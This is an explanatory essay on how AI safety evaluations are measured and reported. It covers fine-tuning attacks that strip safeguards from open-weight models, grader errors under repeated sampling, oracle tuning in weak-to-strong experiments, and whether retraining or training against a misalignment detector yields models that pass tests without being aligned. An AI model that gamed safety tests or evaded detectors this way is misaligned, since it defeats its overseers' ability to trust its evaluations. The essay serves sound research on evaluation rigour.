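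Suppose a protected model scores 25% after each of 26 attacks and 60% after each of the other two. Its average is 27.5%, which looks like near-complete protection, but an attacker who tries all 28 gets 60%. The average also depends on how many versions of each attack the team includes. Adding ten more versions of a failed attack would lower the average without making the model safer.

An average can still be informative about users who fine-tune a model for an ordinary purpose and weaken its safeguards by accident. They are not searching for the worst outcome, so a typical result describes their risk well. Qi and colleagues accept that safeguards may be useful against such accidents, or may make deliberate attacks harder, provided that developers limit their claims accordingly. They compare this to the rating of burglar-resistant safes, where TL-15 means only that a safe can withstand an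 expert with common tools for 15 minutes.

The critics also give the developers credit for early work on a hard problem. They checked their re-implementations with both teams and write that later versions of either method may do better. They mainly criticise how researchers test such safeguards, and they expect other defences to have the same weaknesses.

### Earlier defences under one protocol

Research on image classifiers had already gone through this cycle. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, write that later tests found flaws in most of the proposed heuristic defences, often using attacks that already existed when the defence appeared. Adversarial training was an exception and held up in re-tests.

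Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TAMPERBENCH*, built a common test for safeguards in open-weight language models. They ran nine attacks on 21 models. For each pair of model and attack, they tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result, measured by StrongREJECT on a scale from 0 to 1, among those where the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a general ability test. Without that limit, some attacks produced models that agreed to everything but could no longer do much.

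Every model scored above 0.74 for harmfulness after at least one attack. Five of the models were protected versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that earlier teams had released, and most of these were about as vulnerable as the original. TAR lowered the worst score from 0.88 to 0.76, but even before any attack its ability score was only 0.18, compared with about 0.45 for the original. On average, CRL did not reduce harmfulness after malicious attacks, but it lowered the score after ordinary fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26, so it may help against accidental harm.

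The result for TAR needs some care because StrongREJECT measures whether a model answers harmful requests, while TAR's developers mainly tried to remove knowledge about weapons. According to Qi and colleagues, the developers had claimed only a marginal effect on refusals.

Hossain and colleagues also re-implemented seven defences and applied each to three models. Four (Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD) stayed within 0.04 of the undefended score on the two post-trained models. Choosing the worst of 40 results inflates these scores a little. If the researchers used all 313 StrongREJECT requests, the inflation at scores near 0.85 is at most about 0.04 on average. That is enough to hide small differences between defences, but far too little to explain why all of them did so badly.

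In this protocol, the attacks got 40 trials each while the defences ran with the default settings from their original papers, so the defences might now be under-tuned. Hossain and colleagues checked this for two defences, Booster and a version of TAR. They searched for the defence settings that best resisted a weakened attack, then repeated the attacker's search.

Tuning clearly helped against the weakened attack. Booster reduced the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model, though only from 0.56 to 0.41 on another. In five of six cases, the tuned defence also reduced the model's ability less than the default one did. None of the large gains carried over to the full-strength attack, where every version still scored 0.82 or higher. A search aimed at that attack might have found better settings.

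These results cover mainly models with up to 8 billion parameters, although early tests on models with 32 and 70 billion gave similar scores. They also cover only safeguards that make a model refuse harmful requests. Methods that keep dangerous material out of a model's knowledge need a separate test.

### Many tries also collect grading errors

An attacker who relies on prompts can ask again. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five models without any special prompting. When they took only each model's most likely answer, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. It also looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but less safe after 1,000 samples per request.

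Unlike an average, a worst-case count becomes more vulnerable to grader error with every extra answer, because a single mistake can make the model appear to fail a request. If a grader wrongly marks 1% of harmless answers as harmful, a model that gives 100 harmless answers to each request will appear to fail on 63% of the requests.

Nguyen and colleagues asked the older model Llama 2 each of 50 harmful requests 100 times, with the wording unchanged. The failure rate was 100% under simple keyword matching, which counts any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a failure, and 50% when a language model graded the answers using detailed instructions. With one answer per request, both graders had given a rate of 0%. Repeated sampling therefore revealed failures that a single answer had missed, but the problem looked twice as large with keyword matching.

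Grading errors probably explain less of the result for Llama-3.1-8B. With the same number of samples, the same grader flagged harmful answers from another model, Olmo-3-7B, on only 17.9% of requests. If the grader's error rate is the same for both models, errors account for at most 18 of Llama's 74 percentage points. This limit may not hold, because Beyer and colleagues found that graders make more mistakes on some models' writing styles than on others'.

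*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares automated graders with human labels for 6,642 answers to harmful requests, most of them from models under attack. In these conditions, the graders often did little better than chance, and attacks that generate many answers gained the most from the graders' errors. But the researchers labelled only answers that another automated grader had marked as harmful. This left out the plain refusals, which are easy to grade, so the graders' accuracy on all answers would be higher. The disputed answers still decide the result of a worst-case count.

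### Noise in the safety score itself

Safety scores also vary when nobody is attacking the model. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small open models on harmless instructions, using five seeds for each model and dataset. They measured how many of SORRY-Bench's 440 unsafe requests each version fulfilled. In the most extreme case, two versions that differed only in their seed fulfilled 73% and 82% of the requests.

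Part of that gap comes from the test, because the models sampled their answers at random. With 440 requests, sampling alone could produce an average difference of up to five points between the highest and lowest of five scores. The rest presumably comes from training, and scores still differed between seeds when the researchers turned off random sampling. Most of the other cases varied less, but if this case were typical, the standard deviation between runs would be about four points. By the earlier power calculation, a team with five runs per method could reliably detect only gaps of about eight points or more, and eight points was the gap in the invented study.

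Fine-tuning made both models more harmful with every dataset and seed, so the main finding held despite the noise. A smaller effect was less clear. Sampling more randomly raised the average harmfulness of the Llama models, but the ranges overlapped so much that a team with one seed might have concluded the opposite. Fraser and colleagues ask reviewers to consider whether five runs of one model might be worth more than single runs of five models.

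Individual refusals are less stable than refusal totals. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) gave 876 harmful requests to four models and sampled 20 answers to each request, at several levels of randomness. A grader labelled every answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one label.

Some of these changes depend on how partial help is counted. The average share of unstable requests fell from 24.9% to 11.4% when Larsen counted it as refusal, and to 17.8% when he counted it as compliance. The grader also added some noise, and for one model it gave mixed labels to 9 of the 154 requests where all five answers were identical to the last character. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable, while those about self-harm hardly varied, so the overall rate is a poor measure of instability on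 the most dangerous requests. Larsen tested only models with 7 to 12 billion parameters.

A total score hides most of this instability because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Even if a quarter of all requests were coin flips, the standard deviation of the total would be only 2.5 percentage points on a test of 100 requests and 0.8 on one of 876. A comparison of average refusal rates can therefore still be reliable if the gap is large enough, but a single helpful answer can refute a claim that a model never helps with a certain request.

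### Why researchers keep using small tests

Beyer and colleagues sort such errors into three stages: choosing the test requests, running the attack, and scoring the answers. At the attack stage, they found that mishandling blank spaces in the text could cut an attack's success rate by 28%. A team with this bug would overrate its safeguard and might not notice, because the error is hard to spot in the output.

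A defence can also be fitted too closely to the attack used to train it. Beyer and colleagues describe a model whose developers had trained it against one automated attack. The model was fairly resistant to other attacks with the same goal, but remained vulnerable to one that worked differently. Testing it only against similar attacks would have missed this vulnerability.

Beyer and colleagues also give practical reasons for current testing practices. Some attacks need hundreds of thousands of model evaluations for a single request, so larger tests could shut out academic groups with little computing power. Shared testing software exists, but researchers often find it inflexible or unreliable, and universities give little credit for maintaining it. Automated graders make mistakes, but people can't read millions of answers. They add that image generation advanced quickly despite widely criticised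 metrics, which suggests a field can make progress with imperfect tests.

Small tests save money for the team that runs them, but if every paper uses its own selection of requests, the next team has to pay to rerun all the baselines before it can compare results.

The best argument for small tests is that a large effect shows up even in a small sample. Beyer and colleagues mention a study that needed only 50 requests to show convincingly that its attacks worked on nearly every one. The argument is stronger for attacks than for safeguards, because a safeguard that stops an attack on all 50 requests could still fail on up to 6% of similar ones. The test also doesn't show whether the safeguard would stop an attack that the team did not try.

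## Tuning with answers that real use will not supply

Oracle tuning means choosing a method's settings using labels or test results that nobody would have in real use. The resulting score can mislead a developer who has to choose settings without that information, even if the team describes every trial, gives the baseline the same number of trials, and removes selection inflation by confirming the winning score on fresh questions.

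Ordinary tuning uses true answers too. A team that builds a spam filter can label a few hundred extra emails and pick the learning rate that makes the filter most accurate on them, and anyone who adopts the filter can do the same. Whether a search counts as oracle tuning therefore depends on whether true answers will be available where people use the method. Some safety training methods are meant for tasks that people can't grade, such as judging whether a million lines of code are safe to run. Researchers have to test these methods on tasks with known answers, so they have the answers when they choose a learning rate or a stopping point.

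### A worked example

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, set up an experiment that many later studies copied. A small model, the weak supervisor, labels a set of examples and makes many mistakes. A larger model, the strong student, trains on those labels. The supervisor stands in for people, and the student for a model more capable than they are. Another copy of the larger model trains on the true answers and provides a ceiling. The measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

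PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means weak labels worked as well as true ones.

Suppose the supervisor is right on 70% of questions and the ceiling is 90%. A team with a new training method tries two learning rates and two stopping points, and uses a test so large that chance hardly affects the scores.

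| Setting | Agreement with weak labels | Accuracy on true answers | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low learning rate, stopped halfway | 80% | 80% | 0.50 |
| Low learning rate, full training | 84% | 77% | 0.35 |
| High learning rate, stopped halfway | 82% | 82% | 0.60 |
| High learning rate, full training | 88% | 74% | 0.20 |

With the true answers, the team would choose the high learning rate stopped halfway and report 82%. With only the weak labels, it would choose the setting that agrees with them most, which scores 74%. The share of the gain over the supervisor that remains is

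(74 − 70) / (82 − 70) = 1/3

The ceiling cancels out, so a reader can calculate this share without knowing it.

Weak labels are a poor guide here because a student that copied all of them would agree with them perfectly but be no more accurate than they are. In this example, even picking a setting at random would do better, averaging 78%.

Suppose an existing method reaches 76% with settings chosen by the weak labels. If the team tunes only its own method with the true answers, it will report a six-point lead, but a developer who adopts the method will end up two points worse off. Rerunning the winning setting with new seeds and questions won't reveal this, because that setting does score 82%. To detect the problem, someone would have to choose the settings again using only the weak labels.

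### Plain training against specialised methods

Researchers in image classification faced this problem earlier. In domain generalization, a classifier is trained on several kinds of images, such as photographs and sketches, and then tested on a kind that was not in its training data, such as cartoons. By definition, the developer has no labelled cartoons to tune on. Some researchers did not explain in their papers how they had chosen their settings, so they may have used the test images.

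*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared plain training, which minimises the average error on all the training images, with eight specialised methods on seven datasets. The study tried 20 random settings for each method and test domain, chose among them by three different rules, and repeated the whole process three times, training 45,900 networks in total. The table gives average accuracy over all seven datasets and for Colored MNIST alone, where the link between a digit's colour and its label changes from domain to domain. IRM is a specialised method that looks for features whose relation to the label stays the same across domains.

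| Images used to choose the settings | Plain training, all datasets | Best specialised method, all datasets | Plain training, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the training domains | 67.0% | 67.2% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Each training domain, left out in turn | 63.8% | 64.7% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Images from the test domain (oracle) | 68.9% | 69.4% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

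No method beat plain training by more than one point on average under any of the rules. On Colored MNIST, comparing oracle-tuned IRM with ordinarily tuned plain training would give IRM an 18-point lead. The lead would shrink to 12 points if both methods were tuned with the oracle, and would disappear if both were tuned on held-out images from the training domains.

The oracle result for IRM still has some research value because it shows that good settings existed among the 20, so a better selection rule might find them. But the benefit was limited to that dataset. On the other six, IRM trailed plain training by nearly two points on average, even with the oracle.

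Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete. They accept oracle results as a stepping stone if researchers label them clearly and limit access to the test domain, since with unlimited access a team could train on it. In their oracle experiments, they evaluated each setting on the test domain only once and did not choose among checkpoints. They add that their results do not refute the specialised methods, which might also improve with the larger network and stronger data augmentation that helped plain training.

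*Stronger Than You Think* (2025), a benchmark for training on cheap, error-prone labels, also trains a model on only the small set of correct labels set aside for validation. It counts the cheap labels as useful only if they add significantly to what this model can do. If they don't, a developer who has enough correct labels for tuning would do better to train on the correct labels instead.

### Labels for groups

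A classifier can have high average accuracy and still fail on a small group of cases, such as patients at one hospital. Some methods for improving accuracy on the group where it is lowest need no group labels in training, but their developers choose the settings by worst-group accuracy, which requires those labels.

Suppose that 5% of cases belong to a minority group. Setting A is right on 96% of the majority and 60% of the minority, while setting B is right on 92% of the majority and 85% of the minority. Overall accuracy is 94.2% for A and 91.7% for B, so a developer without group labels would choose A. A researcher who used group labels to choose B could report 85% for the worst group and truthfully say that training used no group labels, even though tuning with them raised that score by 25 points.

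Developers can often get this kind of oracle, because a developer who knows which groups matter can usually label a few hundred cases. In weak-to-strong training, the developer doesn't know where the labels are wrong, which is why Burns and colleagues describe this setting as a particularly difficult version of the problem.

### How true answers entered weak-to-strong experiments

Burns and colleagues say they checked their results against the true answers many times while developing their methods. They kept their largest model, GPT-4, and about half of their 22 language tasks out of that process. On the language tasks, they also used agreement with the weak labels to decide when to stop training. A real developer could do something similar by tuning on smaller models and on tasks that people can grade, then hoping the settings carry over.

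Burns and colleagues measured how much early stopping would help if the true answers were used to choose the stopping point. On the language tasks, this raised PGR by 15 percentage points over training to the end and by 10 over stopping by the weak labels, so stopping by the weak labels captured about a third of the possible benefit. When the student was a reward model for ChatGPT, using the true answers added about 5 points over training to the end. Burns and colleagues call this "cheating" and say that it is not a valid method.

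Their main improvement on the language tasks was much larger. They added a term to the training loss that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the weak labels. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. When the models differ this much, replacing weak-label stopping with ideal stopping would add about 15 points to ordinary training and 5 to training with the confidence term. Using ideal stopping for both methods would therefore reduce the 55-point lead by only about 10 points.

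Choosing the method itself is harder without true answers. The confidence term worked best on language tasks. On chess puzzles, the best method was training a series of intermediate models, each on labels from the one before. On reward modelling, the best method was extra training on the text of the chatbot answers. None of these methods worked on all three kinds of task. A developer with a task that nobody can grade would not know which to use, and so should expect a worse result than the best one for each kind of task.

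EleutherAI repeated the experiment with open models, a supervisor with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 8 billion, and used only the weak labels to decide when to stop training. The student beat its supervisor on all 21 datasets where there was room for a difference, so the basic effect does not depend on oracle stopping. The confidence term helped on 16 of the 21, but the average improvement was not significant (p = 0.135). This was a weak test of the term, because Burns and colleagues had also found little benefit at that size. EleutherAI concludes from the differences between tasks that developers will need a validation set with labels more reliable than ordinary human supervision.

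Theory doesn't remove the need for a stopping rule either. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) proves that, in a simplified model with abundant data, a student can outperform its supervisor if training stops at a suitable time, but the proof does not help a developer recognise that time from weak labels. The paper also finds that early stopping is not strictly required when data is finite, so the problem may be milder in practice.

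### Methods that need no labels

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) had a language model label its own training examples. A program searches for labels that the model can predict from one another and that do not contradict each other. The main setting, α, balances these two aims. The researchers started with α at 50 and sometimes lowered it to 20 or 30, depending on how fast the search ran, without using validation data.

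The researchers used the true answers to tune a rival method, CCS, rather than their own. CCS looks for a direction in a model's internal activations that separates true statements from false ones. Its results depend on which layer it examines, and it can't determine which end of the direction means "true". The researchers reported its results for the layer and direction that scored highest on the true answers. Their own method still scored higher by 10 points on checking mathematics, 28 on truthfulness and 15 on judging which answer was more helpful and harmless. These results are more convincing because the tuning favoured CCS.

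In another experiment, they defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, and their method did no better than guessing. The search could still have found labels that fitted together well, so a developer without the true labels could have missed the failure.

Tuning with answers that real use will not supply matters less when a wide range of settings works well. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) presents a method that needs neither human feedback nor an explicit reward model, but it examines the method's main setting using explicit rewards and win rates, which a developer in the intended situation might not have. Every value from 0 to 0.5 did well and only higher ones did badly, so a default taken from another task would probably work.

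True answers can also guide the search for training methods that don't use those answers. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues let AI agents invent training methods and told the agents the PGR of every attempt. The researchers acknowledge that this essentially turned their test set into a validation set.

### Retraining until the tests pass

A developer deciding whether to release a model cannot look up whether it is safe, and has only safety tests, which miss some unsafe models. If a model fails, the developer can change something and train again until a model passes.

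Bayes' rule gives the value of a pass:

odds of safe after a pass = odds of safe before × P(pass if safe) / P(pass if unsafe)

Suppose 90% of safe models pass and 10% of unsafe ones do. A pass then multiplies the odds that a model is safe by nine. If half of all training runs produce a safe model, a pass raises those odds from 1:1 to 9:1, a probability of 90%.

If the developer knows that half of the runs produce safe models, and each run is an independent draw, a pass on the tenth attempt is exactly as strong evidence of safety as a pass on the first, because the failures of the nine discarded models give no information about the tenth.

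In practice, nobody knows that rate, and runs by one team share data, code and ideas. Suppose the developer considers two possibilities equally likely: the approach produces safe models 90% of the time, or only 10% of the time. The average is still one half. But a good approach fails the tests 18% of the time and a bad one 82% of the time, so every failure is evidence that the approach is bad. If the second attempt passes, the probability that the model is safe is

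(0.18 × 0.81 + 0.82 × 0.09) / (0.18 × 0.82 + 0.82 × 0.18) = 74%

The chances that a run is safe and passes are 0.81 and 0.09 under the two approaches. The total chances of a pass are 0.82 and 0.18, the last factors in the denominator.

| First pass comes on attempt | Safe, if half of runs are known to be safe | Safe, if the approach may be good or bad |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 90% | 74% |
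| 3 | 90% | 59% |
| 5 | 90% | 51% |
| 10 | 90% | 50% |

If the developer reports only the final pass, readers will get 90% when the right figure after ten attempts is 50%. The nine failed runs are hidden tuning effort, and omitting them changes the conclusion even though the tests and the passing score are genuine.

An approach that never produces a safe model can also pass if it is tried enough times. A single attempt passes 10% of the time, but at least one of ten attempts passes 65% of the time, by the same formula as for repeated attacks on a safeguard.

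All of these figures depend on the tests' sensitivity, which is the share of unsafe models they catch. *Calibrating alignment evals* points out that a 97% pass rate means something very different at 60% sensitivity than at 99%. In the example with a known rate of one half, a model that passes has a 69% chance of being safe at the lower sensitivity and a 99% chance at the higher one. To measure sensitivity, developers need models that they know to be unsafe. They can deliberately train some models to misbehave, but models that become unsafe by accident may be harder to catch.

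### Choosing among runs or training against the test

A developer could penalize a model during training for failing the tests, instead of discarding models that fail. The post *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* argues that penalizing failure is much worse than discarding failed models. In its example, only 10% of training ideas produce an aligned model, meaning one with the goals its developers intended. The test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones, but a small change to the weights is enough to make a failing misaligned model pass.

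If the developer discards failures, the odds rise from 1:9 to 1:1, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the developer trains against the test, the small change is the easiest way to avoid the penalty. Models that would have failed now pass without becoming aligned, so the chance stays near 10%. The 50% follows from Bayes' rule, but the author presents the 10% as a judgement about how training would probably go.

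The post compares this to searching for a French speaker by asking passers-by to translate a sentence. The test works well unless you put the sentence on a poster first, because then anyone can look up the translation.

The calculation for discarding assumes that test results do not influence what the developer tries next. In practice, developers study a failure and change the recipe. If they fix only the behaviour that the tests caught, unsafe models will pass more often. If the pass rate for unsafe models rose from 10% to 45%, a pass would only double the odds that a model is safe, instead of multiplying them by nine. The author accepts that developers can overfit to a validation test, but says that in practice this is much less of a problem than training on the test. The automatic searches run by Schröder and colleagues are consistent with this view, since they overstated accuracy by only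 a few points on average. However, those searches chose settings for ordinary classifiers, and a model that can recognise a test might behave differently. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, warns that optimisation pressure on AI research agents would concentrate their mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

The developer also needs some ideas that work and a test that can distinguish them from those that don't. If 1% of models are aligned and these are only twice as likely to pass as the others, a pass raises the probability that a model is aligned to just 2%. Passing five independent tests of that quality would raise it to 24%, but tests that miss the same misaligned models would add much less.

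A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, disputes that discarding is always better, because training on a test can produce more aligned models even if it ruins the test. In the example, discarding gives 50% aligned models, so training would be better if it raised the share from 10% to 60%, even if every model then passed the test. The reply considers this most plausible early in training, when a model may be too weak to fake the answers and its values have not settled. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* likewise treats training against a detector as an option that is more useful when the detector is harder to fool.

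Cost also matters, because only 18% of the models in the example pass and a developer would need between five and six full training runs on average to get one that does. In the reply's hypothetical, each run costs $10 billion. A developer who can afford only one run would have no other model to choose and may have to use one that failed.

If a good test and several attempts are available, the reply recommends using the failures to identify bad training ideas and dropping them instead of drawing from the same list again. In the example where an approach is either good or bad, two failures reduce the probability that it is good from 50% to less than 5%.

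## Reporting the effort and comparing methods at equal effort

A reader can take nine failed training runs into account only if the developer reports them. The easiest remedy for hidden tuning effort is a form on which authors declare it. Stronger remedies are to measure the effort, have the team commit to a plan in advance, or put the same amount of work into both methods, but each is harder to carry out.

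### What NeurIPS asks authors to disclose

Authors who submit to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, fill in a checklist that later appears with their paper. In the 2026 version, NeurIPS asks for training details, including "hyperparameters, how they were chosen". It also asks for error bars and what kind of variation they capture. Authors should disclose whether the whole project used more compute than the reported experiments, for example because of "preliminary or failed experiments that didn't make it into the paper".

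Full answers would reveal much of a team's effort but not how the team divided it between methods. In the invented study, the team could truthfully write that it had trained 17 models and reported two, without disclosing that 16 of the runs went to the new method. An earlier form, the *Machine Learning Paper Reproducibility Checklist*, covered effort more directly, including the range of hyperparameters considered and the exact number of training and evaluation runs. If authors gave those numbers separately for each method, readers would easily see the imbalance.

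Authors may also answer no. NeurIPS says this is generally not grounds for rejection and gives the cost of computing error bars as an example of a proper justification. *MetaDefense* (2025), which presents a defence against harmful fine-tuning, reports no error bars, explaining that its improvements are large, the experiments are expensive, and single runs are standard in the field. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026) also cites the cost. A large improvement makes seed noise a less likely explanation, but it doesn't rule out a badly tuned baseline. Both papers answer yes to the hyperparameter question and simply name the section that contains the details.

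Answers about computing can give just as little detail. *Causal Edit Serialization* (2026) answers yes and gives its recorded training hours, but leaves preliminary experiments out of the total. *Can LLMs Learn by Teaching for Better Reasoning?* (2024) answers no, because the project had run loosely for about ten months and the team had not recorded the information. A team can't reconstruct its effort at the submission deadline, so it has to keep a log from the start. These four papers show that the form permits such answers, but not how often authors give them.

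### Whether checklists change practice

The best evidence comes from research on language processing. In *Reproducibility in NLP*, Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023) analysed 10,405 checklists from four conferences in 2020 and 2021. The checklist came from *Show Your Work*, the paper that introduced the tuning-curve estimate, and covered the search ranges, the number of search trials and the rule for choosing the winning configuration. They compared the answers for accepted papers with a manual check of 50 papers from 2018, before the checklist existed. Reporting had increased for eight of the ten items they could compare, but it hardly changed between the four conferences.

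The true increase is probably smaller, because outside readers checked the 2018 papers while authors reported on the later ones themselves. At NeurIPS 2019, 38.8% of submissions claimed to provide code, but at least one reviewer confirmed this for only 27.7% of submissions. Reviewers may have missed some links, but some authors probably claimed too much. Magnusson and colleagues also found that papers with more yes answers were more likely to be accepted, except that papers with all yes answers fell below the trend. They suspect that some of these papers' authors answered yes to everything without checking.

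Reviewers disagree about how much the answers help. According to *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020), 34% of reviewers at NeurIPS 2019 found them useful. At two of the language conferences, 77% of papers had reviewers who mostly considered them at least somewhat useful, but those reviewers could choose a middle option. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (2026) examined 3,124 checklists from a 2025 conference. In the main track, self-reported compliance was better on reproducibility than on ethics and social impact.

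Keita and Homan (2026), in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, argue that forms of this kind can't work against deliberate omission. They are right, since a dishonest author can tick yes. Their statistical evidence is weaker. They cite a 2018 survey of 400 papers, none of which documented every variable needed for reproduction. The survey appeared before the big conferences introduced their checklists, so it can't show that the checklists failed.

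### Checking the answers against the code

Conferences can have someone compare the declarations with the code. In *ReproBridge* (2026), AI agents read papers alongside their released code and found 41 contradictions about hyperparameters across 26 papers. In one case, the paper gave a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, while the training scripts and 171 saved configuration files used 10⁻³. The agents did not run the code for this audit, so it doesn't show which value produced the published scores. Anyone who retrained that method as a baseline from the paper alone would use a tenth of the learning rate in the code.

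*Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) describes an audit of all 36 papers accepted at a small conference, STAI-X 2026. For every table and figure, authors stated which command reproduced it, what output to expect and how much the numbers might vary. An AI agent then tried the code where feasible, and people decided which problems to raise. Checks were unsuccessful for 85 of the 133 results, but 68 of those required nothing from the authors, for example because they had declared a limitation in advance. Three of the 48 successful checks still revealed something that needed explanation or repair. The audit raised 20 issues in ten papers, and the conference would not publish a paper until its authors had resolved the issues raised about it.

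An audit like this catches missing code and mismatched settings, but it examines only what the authors submit. If a team deletes the scripts for fifteen abandoned runs, the remaining code may still reproduce the winning run perfectly. Checking only the manuscript is even weaker. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024) describes an AI assistant that compared authors' answers with their papers and suggested improvements, such as explaining the choice of hyperparameters. Dong and colleagues recount a test with deliberately misleading input, which showed that rewriting the explanations could get an unchanged paper a better assessment.

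Researchers could use signed records to count abandoned runs. Keita and Homan built K-Veritas, a program that monitors each run and sends a record to an independent service, which signs it so that later changes are detectable. The service also registers failed and interrupted runs, so the final record shows how many runs took place and how many the researchers kept. Keita and Homan acknowledge that a team can still do runs outside the program and that a tampered operating system could give it false data. The system also requires a trusted outside party to hold the signing key. For an honest team, the main benefit is an accurate count that nobody has to reconstruct later.

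### Reporting standards for safety tests

Safety evaluations are beginning to get their own reporting standards. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) sets out what AI developers should report about tests for chemical and biological dangers. For some criteria, developers can make a general statement about a whole suite of tests instead of giving details about each one. The standard covers tests of a particular model, so even when a developer follows it, readers may not learn how many training recipes the developer tried before that model passed.

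*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) addresses method comparison more directly. In its plan for preference-training experiments, every method starts from the same checkpoint for each seed and uses the same number of answer pairs, training steps, generated tokens and judge queries. Researchers must choose hyperparameters and stopping rules without seeing the final paired results. The unit of comparison is the training seed, not the test prompt.

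Methods that match in training steps can still differ in tuning budget. Two methods may each train for 1,000 steps in the reported run, even though one team tried 30 settings to find its recipe and the other tried one. A complete standard would need both the number of training steps and the number of settings tried.

### Tuning curves and sensitivity scores

A team that has recorded the score of every trial can publish a tuning curve without any further training. Readers can then compare the methods at a budget they could match, instead of at the budget used in the paper. For a baseline with a single trial, the curve is a single point, so requiring curves would also show that the team did not tune the baseline. The curve leaves out any trials the team ran before recording began, and it usually describes only one model and dataset.

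Developers often want to know whether they will have to tune again for their own model. Eimer and colleagues' results in reinforcement learning suggest that they may. In their sweeps, the worst value of a hyperparameter scored within one standard deviation of the best in only 7 of 126 cases. One or two hyperparameters usually had the largest effect on each task, but these differed between tasks.

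Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a score for this dependence. After putting the results from different tasks on a common scale, they calculate

sensitivity = average of the best score on each task − best average score of any single setting

The researcher can choose new settings for every task in the first term, but must use one setting for all tasks in the second. The same calculation could use different language models instead of tasks. This invented example has two safety methods, each with two settings, and two models.

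| Method and setting | Model 1 | Model 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, setting 1 | 84% | 64% | 74% |
| A, setting 2 | 66% | 82% | 74% |
| B, setting 1 | 79% | 77% | 78% |
| B, setting 2 | 76% | 78% | 77% |

With separate tuning for each model, A averages 83% and B 78.5%. With one setting for both models, A drops to 74% and B to 78%. A's sensitivity is therefore 9 points and B's is 0.5. Researchers who tuned for every model would recommend A, but a developer who copied one of their settings to another model would probably do better with B.

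Adkins and his co-authors applied their score to PPO with several common ways of normalising its data. Their results suggest that some of the apparent improvements came with greater reliance on tuning for each task. The tuned performance scores alone would not have shown this.

The sensitivity score requires many runs because noise alone can make a method look sensitive. Suppose that 20 settings are equally good on each of four models, and that a 100-question test gives each measured result an independent standard error of five points. Picking the best setting separately for each model inflates the first term by 9.3 points on average. Averaging over the four models halves both the error and the inflation in the second term. The method would therefore appear to have a sensitivity of about 4.7 points, even though its settings make no difference.

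### Contests with a fixed tuning budget

Contest organisers can set the tuning budget instead of trusting each team to report it. AlgoPerf, a contest run by the industry consortium MLCommons, compares algorithms for training neural networks by how quickly they reach a target score on fixed hardware. In one division, each entrant submits a single range of hyperparameters for all the tasks, and the organisers draw five settings from it for each task. In the other, the algorithm must work without any tuning by the user.

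*Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg and colleagues, 2025) reported on the first round, which attracted 18 submissions from ten teams. Distributed Shampoo, an optimizer that adjusts whole matrices of weights together, won the division with tuning and was about 28% faster than the contest's baseline. A version of AdamW that needs no learning-rate schedule won the other division. Distributed Shampoo's result roughly agrees with the advantage of about 1.3 times that Wen, Hall and colleagues found for such optimizers on small language models after tuning AdamW properly, which makes it more likely that the gain comes from the method.

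AlgoPerf also addresses the choice of which range of settings to search, which equal trial counts leave open. Cooper and colleagues showed with Adam that this range can decide which algorithm wins, even when the differences are statistically significant. In AlgoPerf, each team chooses the range for its own algorithm, so it can't blame a loss on someone else's choice. However, the limit applies only after submission, and a team may spend months refining its range on the public tasks beforehand. The organisers reduce this advantage by adding altered tasks that entrants have not seen, but they can't measure how much tuning each team did before submitting.

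Safety researchers have tried fixed budgets on a small scale. Hossain and colleagues tuned two defences against a weakened fine-tuning attack and gave each search 30 trials. They gave every fine-tuning attack the same range of hyperparameters and 1,350 training examples. A developer could evaluate a new defence under the same rules, but would still have to choose which attack to tune against, because the gains against the weakened attack did not carry over to the full one.

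### Preregistration

Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses, methods and analysis plan before collecting the data. In a registered report, a journal also reviews the plan and commits to publishing the results, whatever they are, if the researchers follow the plan. Machine learning workshops have tried reviewing plans, but preregistration remains far more common in medicine and psychology.

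*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) proposes a template for studies that treat language models as participants, for example to see whether they share human biases. The table lists the main choices the template would fix in advance.

| Choice | What researchers write down in advance |
|---|---|
| Model | The exact version or checkpoint |
| Sampling | Temperature, seeds, and limits on tokens, time and retries |
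| Prompt | The full text, including system messages and examples |
| Outcome | The main measure, the statistical test and the rule for interpreting it |
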